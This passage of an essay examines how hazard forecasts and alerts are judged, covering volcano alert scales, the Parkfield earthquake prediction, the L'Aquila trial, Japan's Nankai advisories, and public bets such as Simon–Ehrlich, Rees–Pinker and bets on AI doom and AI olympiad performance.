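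They recommend raising alerts more freely, since observatories raised the alert late or not at all for 151 eruptions and lowered it too soon before only five. It is more relevant to compare the 151 with the 59 alerts that no eruption followed, some of which may have cost a town as much as the notice at Long Valley did. Whether more alerts would be worthwhile depends on how many people live nearby and what they are asked to do.

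### Scales that describe and scales that forecast

Most alert scales do not explicitly forecast eruptions. New Zealand's describes current activity, and scientists discuss what might happen next in separate bulletins, which can explain uncertainty and change daily. When an alert level includes a time window, people tend to read it as a promise, as they did at Pinatubo. The USGS director gave a more basic reason for scrapping the three-level system used at Long Valley, saying that the system, which came from weather forecasting, worked less well for hazards that nobody can predict.

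A description can still mislead people who treat it as a forecast. On 27 September 2014, Japan's Mount Ontake erupted while hikers crowded its summit, leaving 63 people dead or missing. The alert level was 1 out of 5, which the Japan Meteorological Agency then labelled "normal". Small earthquakes had become more frequent about two weeks earlier, but the agency had judged that they did not justify raising the level. It later changed the label to say that activity could increase.

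Forty-seven people were on Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, when it erupted on 9 December 2019, and 22 of them died. Three weeks earlier, scientists had raised the alert from Level 1 to Level 2, the highest level on that scale for a volcano that is not erupting. They said in a bulletin that eruptions might be becoming more likely than normal, but tours continued. Whakaari would count as a success by Winson and colleagues' definitions, because scientists raised the alert before the eruption. Tourists, though, needed to know the chance of an eruption during a visit of an hour or two.

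Steam largely drove both eruptions. Underground water can flash into steam with little warning, so even a well-run alert system will miss some of these explosions. A low alert level should therefore reassure people in a crater less than residents of a town 20 kilometres away.

### Unrest without a clear end

Waiting periods of days or weeks suit a crisis like Pinatubo's, where the main eruption came just over two months after the first steam explosions. They help less at Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic crater west of Naples where the ground has been rising since 2005. Italy's civil protection authorities raised the alert there from green to yellow, the second of four levels, in 2012, and it was still yellow in 2025, when earthquakes reached magnitude 4.6. Scientists disagree about how much of the uplift comes from magma and how much from hot fluids.

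Years without an eruption do not show that such an alert was mistaken. In May 1991 the Pinatubo team knew that Rabaul, in Papua New Guinea, had had similar unrest in the 1980s without erupting. Rabaul erupted in September 1994, after little more than a day of intense earthquakes.

Some agencies now publish conditions for lowering an alert as well as raising it. In its current scheme, the Philippine agency PHIVOLCS lists "step-down criteria" that a volcano must meet before it lowers the alert level. This makes it harder to lower an alert because people have grown tired of it.

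The Greek island of Santorini had a much shorter scare. Thousands of earthquakes struck the seabed to its north-east in early 2025, and more than 10,000 people left. The authorities closed schools and declared an emergency, then relaxed the measures as the earthquakes died away. Nothing erupted, so a forecast of an eruption would have been wrong. But researchers later concluded that magma had pushed through the crust and stopped a few kilometres below the seabed, so an alert about moving magma would have been correct.

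## Earthquake precursors, the Parkfield prediction and the L'Aquila trial

Earthquakes come with less warning than eruptions, and seismologists have never found a sign that reliably precedes a large one. Their most determined search took place at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) predicted when the next one would occur.

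They numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6 and fitted a straight line to the dates. The 1934 earthquake had come about a decade early, so they left it out, suspecting that a magnitude 5 shock two days before had set the fault off prematurely. The line through the other five was

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number

which puts the seventh earthquake in early 1988. The 95% confidence interval ran 5.2 years either side, so they expected the earthquake before 1993.

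The model of the fault behind the Parkfield prediction made it a risky one. The model assumed that strain builds up at a steady rate and that the fault breaks when the strain reaches a fixed limit. A nearby shock could trigger the earthquake early, but nothing could delay it. If the predicted window closed without an earthquake, the model was almost certainly wrong.

The window was narrow mainly because Bakun and Lindh had left out the 1934 earthquake. The same calculation on all six dates gives 1983, plus or minus about 17 years, which would have kept the window open until about 2000. Bakun and Lindh were more cautious in a note at the end of the paper than in the main text. They admitted that the 95% interval meant very little with so few earthquakes, and that another method gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993. If earthquakes struck Parkfield at random, at the same average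 rate, the chance was 31%.

Suppose a reader was 80% confident that the earthquakes were regular and not random. If regularity implied a 95% chance of an earthquake by 1993, which was the figure newspapers reported, the reader's confidence should have fallen to 22% when none occurred. If it implied only a 67% chance, confidence should have fallen to 66%.

### Waiting for a sign

A Chinese success had raised hopes of short-term warnings. In February 1975, after a burst of small earthquakes, officials alerted the city of Haicheng shortly before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake. Roeloffs and Langbein recall in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* that prediction research then seemed close to a breakthrough. In July 1976 an earthquake destroyed another Chinese city, Tangshan, and killed about 240,000 people. Officials gave no warning, and there were no such foreshocks, so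 a method that relied on them could not have predicted the earthquake.

Other signs seemed to precede earthquakes at Parkfield. In 1966, visiting seismologists noticed fresh cracks along the fault 12 days before the earthquake, and an irrigation pipe that crossed the fault broke nine hours before it. The fault may already have begun to slip slowly. Near-identical foreshocks of magnitude 5.1 came 17 minutes before the earthquakes of 1934 and 1966. But there were no reports of foreshocks before the earthquakes of 1881, 1901 and 1922, so even the best-documented sign was known to have preceded only two of the five earthquakes.

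The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), which reviews predictions for the US Geological Survey (USGS), endorsed the forecast. The council had never approved an earthquake prediction before, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*. The USGS and the state of California each contributed $1 million for instruments. A laser measured distances across the fault several times a week, detecting changes of about a millimetre over 5 to 8 kilometres. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect the rock stretching or shrinking by one part in a billion. Other instruments tracked well water, magnetic fields and radon.

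The scientists also decided in advance which signals would raise an alert. The table gives some of the criteria from a later USGS version of the scheme. Slow movement of the fault could also trigger each alert level.

| Level | Earthquake near the expected starting point | Chance of a magnitude 6 within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| D | Magnitude 3.2 or more | 0.68% |
| C | Magnitude 3.9 or more | 2.8% |
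| B | Magnitude 4.7 or more | 11% |
| A | A repeat of the 1934 and 1966 foreshock | 37% |

Under the original rules, any shock of magnitude 4.5 or more in that area triggered Level A. A magnitude 4.7 shock did so in October 1992, and California warned the public of a 37% chance of a larger earthquake within 72 hours. When the 72 hours ended, officials announced at a news conference that the alert was over. A second Level A alert, in November 1993, was also a false alarm.

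Even if the 37% figure were correct, two such alerts would both fail 40% of the time, so two false alarms do not show that it was too high. A better reason to doubt the figure is that it relied on a handful of past foreshocks and on the belief that the next large earthquake was imminent, as Lindh and Lim (1995) explain in *A Clarification, Correction, and Updating of Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Scenarios*. They also found two algebraic errors in the original calculation, which cancelled out. After the 1985 model failed, they cut the probability after a magnitude 5 shock to 18%. Michael and Jones (1998), in *Seismicity alert probabilities at Parkfield, California, revisited*, also lowered the estimates and found no statistically significant evidence that Parkfield's foreshocks were special.

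An accurate alert might also have come too late. Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that officials took about 30 minutes to issue the second alert, almost twice as long as the time between the foreshock and the earthquake in 1966. For that reason, the project's chief scientist, John Langbein, did not want to wait for a second type of sign before raising an alert. He preferred to keep the trigger and state a lower probability.

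### When the earthquake came

NEPEC asked a working group to review the experiment as the prediction window was closing. Its report, *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, concluded that the model was too simple and that the original prediction should have allowed for the chance that it was wrong. If Bakun and Lindh had given their model even odds of being right, and assumed random timing if it was wrong, their 95% probability would have fallen to 63%. The group still thought Parkfield was the most likely place in the United States to catch a moderate earthquake. It cited estimates of about a 10% chance per year and recommended keeping the instruments running.

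The earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. At 10% a year, there was about a 70% chance that it would have come by then, so its timing was consistent with the revised forecast. It had no foreshock. It broke the expected stretch of fault, but the rupture spread north-west, whereas those of 1922, 1934 and 1966 had spread south-east.

Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the instruments recorded nothing statistically unusual before the earthquake. The patch where it began was probably less than 30 metres across. Roeloffs and Langbein had warned ten years before the earthquake that even the best strainmeters could miss a significant amount of slow slip deep underground. The lack of unusual readings is therefore stronger evidence against useful precursors than against precursors of any kind.

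Most seismologists gave up the idea of a timetable for Parkfield, along with much of their hope that a dense network of instruments would detect a short-term warning sign. Two standard theories of timing also failed. One holds that the wait for the next earthquake depends on how far the fault slipped in the last one, but the fault had regained the strain released by that slip long before the 2004 earthquake. The other holds that a longer wait produces a larger earthquake, but the 2004 earthquake was smaller than the theory predicted after a 38-year wait.

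Defenders of the prediction could still point to the earthquake's location and size. *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic network (CISN), accepts that the timing "clearly failed" but says the earthquake was not late by current models, which allow for more irregular gaps between earthquakes. CISN weakens this defence by using all seven earthquakes, including the one in question, to estimate how irregular the gaps are.

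Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the prediction was vague in several important respects, so an earthquake occurring by chance was reasonably likely to fit its general description. They also complain that newer versions of the theory have more adjustable parts and are harder to prove wrong than Bakun and Lindh's model, which was definite enough to fail.

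### Six months of tremors in L'Aquila

Earthquakes in 1461 and 1703 had largely destroyed L'Aquila, a medieval city in the mountains of central Italy. Small tremors began there in October 2008. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) gives a prosecutor's count of 69 tremors in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March.

Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, began to predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, with four detectors he had built himself. The Italian government later appointed an international commission, which reported in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) that at least two of his predictions were false alarms. The commission found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake. On 30 March, according to Giuliani, officials cited him for causing alarm and banned him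 from making public statements. The same day, a magnitude 4.1 shock, the strongest so far, frightened the city.

The head of Italy's Civil Protection Department sent the national risk commission to L'Aquila the next day. Six scientists discussed the tremors for about an hour. Enzo Boschi, president of the national geophysics institute, said that an earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that he could not rule it out. The commission concluded that there was no reason to call a series of small earthquakes a "sure precursor" of a strong one. This was correct and answered Giuliani, but it did not help residents decide whether to sleep indoors.

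Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told television reporters that there was "no danger". He said that scientists had assured him the situation was favourable because the tremors kept discharging energy. When a journalist suggested a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended the local Montepulciano.

Two of the scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the idea that small shocks helpfully discharge energy. The amounts of energy involved also count against it. One step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. L'Aquila had had one shock of magnitude 4.1, and it would take roughly 2,000 of them to release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

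Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 shock struck. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outside after a tremor, but Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, remembered the official assurances and persuaded his wife and nine-year-old daughter to stay in their flat. At 3.32 the next morning, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought the building down, killing his wife and daughter. The earthquake killed 309 people in total.

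### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged the six scientists and De Bernardinis with manslaughter. More than 5,000 researchers signed an open letter arguing that the seven faced charges for failing to predict an earthquake. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, denied this, telling Hall, "I know they can't predict earthquakes." He accused them of reassuring the public with incomplete and contradictory information, and of failing to assess the danger from the city's many fragile buildings.

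In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, explained his decision in 943 pages and criticised the defendants' "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation", according to Physics World. In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists. It upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis but reduced his sentence to a suspended two years, Eos reported. Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

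Some commentators saw the original verdict as a judgement on bad communication. LSE (2012) described the meeting as a public relations exercise staged to reassure people, and Scientific American's *The L'Aquila Verdict* also argued that science was not on trial. Boschi later said that the meeting had been meant to calm the population, though the scientists had not realised it at the time. On this view, experts who lend their authority to an official message share responsibility for it.

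Others saw a court punishing scientists for an accurate opinion that an official had distorted. Several defendants pointed out that De Bernardinis made his remarks before the meeting began. The appeal judges' decision fits this view better, because they held only De Bernardinis responsible. Romolo Como, who led the prosecution on appeal, told Eos that this seemed "simplistic". The timing of De Bernardinis's remarks is a strong argument for the scientists, but the commission never issued its usual statement, which could have corrected him, and this is the strongest argument against them.

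Civil courts later put some of the blame on the victims. In October 2022 a court in L'Aquila awarded damages over a collapsed block of flats but reduced them by 30% because the residents had stayed indoors after the evening's shocks. In 2024 an appeal court refused damages to seven students' families, who had sued over the reassurances, again finding that staying inside had been careless. These decisions are hard to reconcile with De Bernardinis's criminal conviction, in which the court accepted that his words had persuaded some people to stay inside.

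### A hundredfold rise that stays below 1%

Jordan and colleagues distinguish predicting that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period from forecasting the probability that it will. They recommend operational earthquake forecasting, in which an official body publishes such probabilities and updates them as new earthquakes occur.

The usual models treat every earthquake as capable of triggering others, with larger ones triggering more. Occasionally a triggered earthquake is bigger than the one before it, and only then can seismologists call the earlier one a foreshock. The rate of triggered earthquakes falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the first, so after ten days it is about a tenth of what it was after one. The forecast probability of a larger earthquake therefore falls without anyone having to decide when to lower an alert. When a magnitude 5.0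 earthquake hit Parkfield in December 1994, a seismologist said that the chance of a larger one was declining every hour and would be 2.5% to 5% by the next morning, according to the Los Angeles Times article *5.0 Quake on San Andreas Fault Not Seen as Foreshock*.

The chance of a destructive earthquake on any given day is usually small. L'Aquila had two in the 548 years before 2009, or one every 274 years on average, so the chance on an ordinary day was about 1 in 100,000. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, told Hall that a medium-sized shock during a swarm can raise the risk by a factor of 100 to nearly 1,000.

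| State of the fault | Chance of a destructive earthquake that day |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.001% |
| Risk 100 times higher | 0.1% |
| Risk nearly 1,000 times higher | Just under 1% |

An earlier study of swarms in three other parts of Italy found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks were followed by a major earthquake within several days. Even on that higher estimate, about 98 out of 100 evacuations ordered after such shocks would be false alarms.

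Even a low probability can justify minor precautions. If the chance of a large earthquake is 0.1%, a measure is worth taking if it costs less than a thousandth of the loss it would prevent. That probably rules out evacuating a city for weeks, but it could justify reminding people of their earthquake drill, or a family in an old stone house spending a night in the car. Jordan and colleagues want governments to set the probability threshold for each alert level in advance, based on costs and benefits. An official in L'Aquila could then have said that a large earthquake was perhaps a hundred times more likely than usual but still very unlikely, and told people what to do at that alert level.

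### Japan's one-week advisories

Japan has put a similar idea into practice. On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off the southern island of Kyushu, near one end of the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault that has produced some of the country's worst earthquakes. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory for the trough, saying that a great earthquake was more likely than usual over the following week. It based this on worldwide records, in which six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more were followed within seven days by one of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area, a rate of about 0.4%.

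The official long-term estimate at the time was a 70% to 80% chance within 30 years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.1% a week, so the August shock had raised the risk roughly fourfold. The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes but otherwise carry on as normal. Even so, some towns closed their beaches, and the prime minister cancelled a foreign trip.

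The special call for precautions ended on 15 August, as planned, so nobody had to declare the coast safe. Officials reminded residents that a great earthquake could still happen at any time. The agency has a similar scheme for the northern Pacific coast, first used in December 2025 after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. There it puts the chance of a great earthquake during the week at about 1%.

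No great earthquake came in the week after the August advisory, but this hardly tests the agency's estimate. A week without one had a 99.6% chance if the agency was right and 99.9% if the risk had not risen at all. Even if the agency was right, only about one in 240 such advisories would be followed by a great earthquake.

### Registering models before the earthquakes

Seismologists can learn faster by scoring thousands of small forecasts together. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international programme that began in 2007, works roughly like a registry for medical trials. Researchers submit a forecast, or the computer code that produces one, to a testing centre. The region, range of magnitudes, data source and scoring rules are fixed before the test period starts. When a model needs daily updates, the centre runs the code itself, so the researchers cannot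 adjust the forecast after an earthquake.

The programme grew out of a test in California that ran from 2006 to 2010. Organisers divided the state and its surroundings into more than 7,000 squares, and each team stated how many earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more it expected in each square. Thirty-one such earthquakes occurred. A team gained points for expecting more earthquakes in the squares where they struck, but lost points for the total number it expected across the map, so it could not win just by raising every number.

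Agnès Helmstetter produced one of the most successful forecasts with Yan Kagan and David Jackson, the critics of the Parkfield prediction. The forecast assumed that larger earthquakes will mostly strike where small ones have been common, and it did not require a theory of when a particular fault is due to rupture.

Jordan and colleagues recommend continuously testing every model in official use in this way, against both long-term forecasts and rival models. These tests are most informative about moderate earthquakes, because a single region rarely has a great one in five years. To apply the results to a magnitude 8 in the Nankai Trough, seismologists have to assume that great earthquakes follow the same statistical rules as moderate ones, and checking that assumption could take centuries of records from a single fault.

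## Public bets on catastrophe and progress

People who disagree about a single disaster do not have thousands of small forecasts to score, but they can bet. Both sides must agree in advance on an observation and a deadline, and the odds they accept limit what they can claim to believe. Someone who stakes $100 to win $400 should think they have at least a 20% chance of winning, unless they want something besides the money.

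### Five metals

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb*, which warned that population growth would outrun food and resources. He later wrote that he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity solves itself, because higher prices give people a reason to find more of a resource, use less of it or invent a substitute. Simon offered to take that bet or, more realistically, to bet on raw materials, with Ehrlich choosing the materials and any date more than a year away.

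Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980, for a total of $1,000. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. Simon took the larger risk, since prices can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero.

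The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the metals had lost about 58% of their real value, though the radio station WFDD gives the average fall as 50%. The adjustment mattered because consumer prices had risen by almost 60%. Accounts differ on whether all five metals or only three became cheaper before it was applied.

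The bet used prices as a sign of scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, point out that business cycles, cartels, speculation and political upheaval in mining regions also move prices. They replayed the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99, with an average gain of 12.8%. He would also have won about 60% of the 25-year periods. The decade he bet on was one of the 15 worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

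The 99 bets overlap. One starting in 1950 and another starting in 1951 share nine years, so the century contains only about ten separate decades. In an earlier analysis, which Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon won five of those ten by large margins, and also won a bet over the whole century. The record shows that the winner depended heavily on the starting date, not that Ehrlich was right about scarcity.

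The more closely prices follow scarcity, the more Ehrlich's loss should have changed people's minds, but neither he nor Simon specified how close that link was. Suppose an onlooker thought Ehrlich's view had a 50% chance of being right, and that prices had a 50% chance of falling if it was wrong. If prices had only a 10% chance of falling if he was right, his loss should have cut the onlooker's confidence in his view to 17%. If other influences on prices raised that 10% chance to 35%, confidence should have fallen only to 41%.

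Ehrlich paid but did not accept that his wider warning had failed. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, he still expected a crash sooner or later and pointed to newer threats such as climate change and damage to the ozone layer. He did change his mind about markets. After he died in March 2026, a friend recalled in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) that Ehrlich had admitted knowing too little economics in 1980 to appreciate how well markets could drive down commodity prices.

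The friend also argued that Ehrlich won "in many respects", because a stable climate, clean air and biodiversity have no market price that could show their loss. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who often bets in public, rejects this kind of defence. In *Truth Serum*, on his blog Bet On It, he argued that a bet has force because both sides agree beforehand that the measure counts, so it is ridiculous for the loser to claim later to have really won. Caplan is right about metals, which Ehrlich chose himself. But metal prices don't measure the climate, so losing the bet is very weak evidence against that part of Ehrlich's warning.

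### Fifteen indicators

In May 1995 Simon challenged environmentalists to bet on whether any trend in "material human welfare" would get worse, as The Scientist reported. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied with 15 trends that they expected to worsen by 2004, and offered $1,000 on each. They included:

- more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and higher average temperatures
- less cropland, firewood, rice and wheat per person
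- fewer plant and animal species
- more deaths from AIDS
- a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity

Simon refused to bet on the 15 trends. He compared himself to someone who predicts that athletes will do better at the next Olympics but whose opponents only want to bet on the weather or the state of the track. In *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, Collins traces the comparison to a 1997 interview and quotes Simon's 1995 claim that every measure of "material and environmental welfare" had improved. That claim makes the refusal harder to defend, since many of the trends were environmental.

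The two sides disagreed about what counts as a precursor. Ehrlich and Schneider thought that rising carbon dioxide and shrinking cropland were steps towards disaster, and that anyone who waited for human welfare to fall would find out too late. Simon thought human ingenuity would keep those trends from causing harm. Cropland per person can shrink because farms produce more from each field, as he had predicted, so he could have lost the bet on cropland without any reason to become more worried.

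One of three scholars who analysed the offer wrote in an article for the American Institute for Economic Research that Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends, or on 9 if the comparison runs to the latest available figures. The three scholars still concluded that he was right to refuse. Some of Ehrlich's wins would have been weak evidence, since almost everyone expected carbon dioxide to rise. But deaths from AIDS measure welfare by any standard, and Simon could have bet on those alone.

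Simon proposed measures of health and quality of life instead. These are closer to what people care about, but they can keep improving while the cause of a later disaster builds up. A bet on the link between environmental damage and human welfare would have better matched their disagreement. For example, they could have bet on whether harvests per person would fall in the countries that lost the most soil. The two sides never agreed on terms, and Simon died in 1998. Caplan notes that anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept, so a refusal by itself proves little.

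### A bet on the temperature

The climate scientist James Hansen found a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser, willing to bet him $100 on temperature records. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows reported that Hansen won within six months, when 1990 turned out to be the warmest year by all three measures they used. Ellsaesser said, "I think he lucked out," and added that the result did not change his opinion.

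One warm year is modest evidence, so Ellsaesser was entitled to remain a sceptic. But suppose he had given Hansen's view a 10% chance, and had thought a record year three times as likely if Hansen was right as if Hansen was wrong. His credence should have risen to 25%. He had agreed to pay if he lost, but not to change his mind by any particular amount. The bet was also about a sign of global warming, not the damage it might do.

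### A biological disaster by 2020

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, with a stake of $400 and the winnings going to charity.

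Pinker argued that the odds are against any specific, extreme kind of event that has never happened, and that few people both want to cause mass death and have the skill to do it. Rees replied that years of gradual progress can hide the danger of one sudden loss, and said he fervently hoped to lose the bet.

Covid-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. Rees had won if the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker if it had passed naturally from animals to people. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), the two men explained that most experts in January 2021 favoured a natural origin, but that they agreed at once to postpone the decision because they could not dismiss a leak. By June they thought the bet might never be settled. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, argued that Rees had won.

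The pandemic's origin was still unsettled in September 2026, when *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) called a laboratory origin "plausible, though unproven". The bet specified the size and date of the disaster but not what to do if nobody could establish its cause. A fallback clause could have divided the stake according to the probability that a named panel gave each origin on a fixed date. If the panel had given a leak a 25% probability, Rees's charity would have received $100 and Pinker's $300.

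The blogger Scott Alexander used a rule of this kind in a much larger bet, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* in August 2026. He had bet one or more anonymous opponents that two more years of evidence would not shift polls of superforecasters towards a laboratory leak. The polls hardly moved, and he won $250,000. The rule produced a winner on time, but it made the bet about forecasters' opinions instead of the virus's origin. His win is weak evidence about that origin because he admitted that he was relying at least as much on the observation that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event, and that people rarely change their minds without it.

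### Paying in advance for the end of the world

Rees could have collected his winnings after a pandemic, but someone who makes an ordinary bet on human extinction would lose money if they were wrong and be unable to spend their winnings if they were right. To avoid this problem, the optimist pays first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in January 2017, on terms given in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface.

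To find the probability of doom at which the deal is neutral for the pessimist, compare the repayment they expect to make with what the advance would have grown to:

break-even probability = 1 − advance × (1 + r)^T ÷ repayment

Here r is the yearly return above inflation and T is the number of years. At 2% a year, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years. Yudkowsky expects to repay $200 times the chance that the world survives, which is about $129 if that chance is about 65%. The break-even probability of doom is therefore about 35%. The bet favours him if he thinks doom is more likely than that.

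The 35% figure assumes that Yudkowsky values future money as an investor earning 2% a year would, so the bet does not show that his credence was above 35%. Someone who is short of cash, or would otherwise borrow at a higher rate, may be glad to have $100 now even if they think the world is safe. At 5.5% a year above inflation, $100 doubles in 13 years, so the break-even probability falls to zero.

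Caplan's side of the bet shows even less about the chance of doom. He described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. If the world ends, the money is worthless whether he lent it to Yudkowsky or left it in the bank. If the world survives, he gets $200 instead of $129. He would therefore gain by lending the money even if he thought doom quite likely, unless he wanted to spend it before the end.

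Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. If he thought there was a 30% chance of default, his expected repayment would be $140, barely more than the bank would give him. Collateral would protect him, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 as security for $100 has less to spend before the end than without the bet. A commenter on a later bet of this type, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, raised the same objection.

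With only $100 at stake, other motives can easily matter more than the odds. Yudkowsky had noticed that Caplan always won his public bets, and asked him to announce, as a joke, that Yudkowsky was trying to use this talent to save the world. The joke may have been reason enough for Yudkowsky to take the bet.

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has since accepted two bets with much steeper terms. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI in 2024, and Colbourn or his heirs will repay twice that amount, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030.

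| Pessimist and starting year | Advance | Repayment if the world survives | Equivalent yearly interest above inflation | Break-even probability of doom at a 2% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | About 21% | 46% |
| Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | At least 19% | About 46% |

Few people with savings would borrow at around 20% above inflation, so Colbourn's bets are better evidence that he really expects a disaster. The €10,000 bet is especially convincing because the sum is large. But part of its value to him may have been the immediate donation to a cause he thinks urgent. In the comments on that bet, one participant said the only loans they could get were backed by cryptocurrency and cost about 10% a year.

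Caplan complains that he has never met an "AI doomer" who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 40% still sees a 60% chance of having to repay the debt. Lenders also want income or collateral, and many people who fear a disaster would rather spend money on preventing it than on holidays.

All three bets concern the hazard itself. No one has lost yet, and Caplan wrote in 2026 that he still scoffed at the idea that AI would drive humanity extinct. Survival to 2030 will count against people who were nearly certain of an early disaster, but someone who expects one in 2040 could accept the result and stay just as worried.

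### Bets on what AI can do

Other bettors have looked for events that would settle part of the argument sooner. Yudkowsky tried to find one with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they could not find a clean disagreement about something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that would be settled "before the end of days" (Christiano, 2022). They bet instead on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The table lists their bet and three later ones, with the person or side expecting faster progress named first.

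| Bettors | What AI has to achieve | Deadline | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano | A gold medal at the olympiad | 2025 | 16% against 8%, no money |
| Matthew Barnett and Caplan | A grades on five of six of Caplan's economics exams | January 2029 | Even odds |
| Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus | Eight of ten difficult tasks | End of 2027 | $2,000 against $20,000, to charity |
| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen against Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | Growth of at least 15% in US output per person, within about a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 |

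All four concern capability or its economic effects, not harm. But Christiano did say in advance how losing would change some of his wider views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. He gave a gold medal an 8% chance, so by the averaging rule, four years without one should have lowered the initial 25% and 30% to about 24% and 28%.

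The bettors bet credibility instead of money. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because he had given it twice Christiano's probability. Without a gold medal, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance, not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

Christiano later wrote a detailed resolution rule, reproduced in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before the contest, finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and solve enough of them completely to win gold. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. The rule also tried to clear up confusion about the deadline, because Yudkowsky had once referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which would allow attempts months after the contest.

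In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level, which most forecasters in the existential risk tournament had thought very unlikely. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered and had its results certified. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, according to a comment on his original post.

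Christiano had promised to change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that five of the 2025 problems were easy to medium by the contest's standards and the sixth was exceptionally hard. Solving the five showed greater reliability but no clear new ability, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests, but he earned no credit for that because Yudkowsky had not given a probability to compare it with.

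Christiano's concession settled the medal question, but only new figures from him for 2040 and a hard takeoff would show whether he changed his mind as much as he had planned. Even those would not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Michael Vassar, who took the other side of a separate $500 bet on an olympiad gold, asked his opponent how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating", according to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

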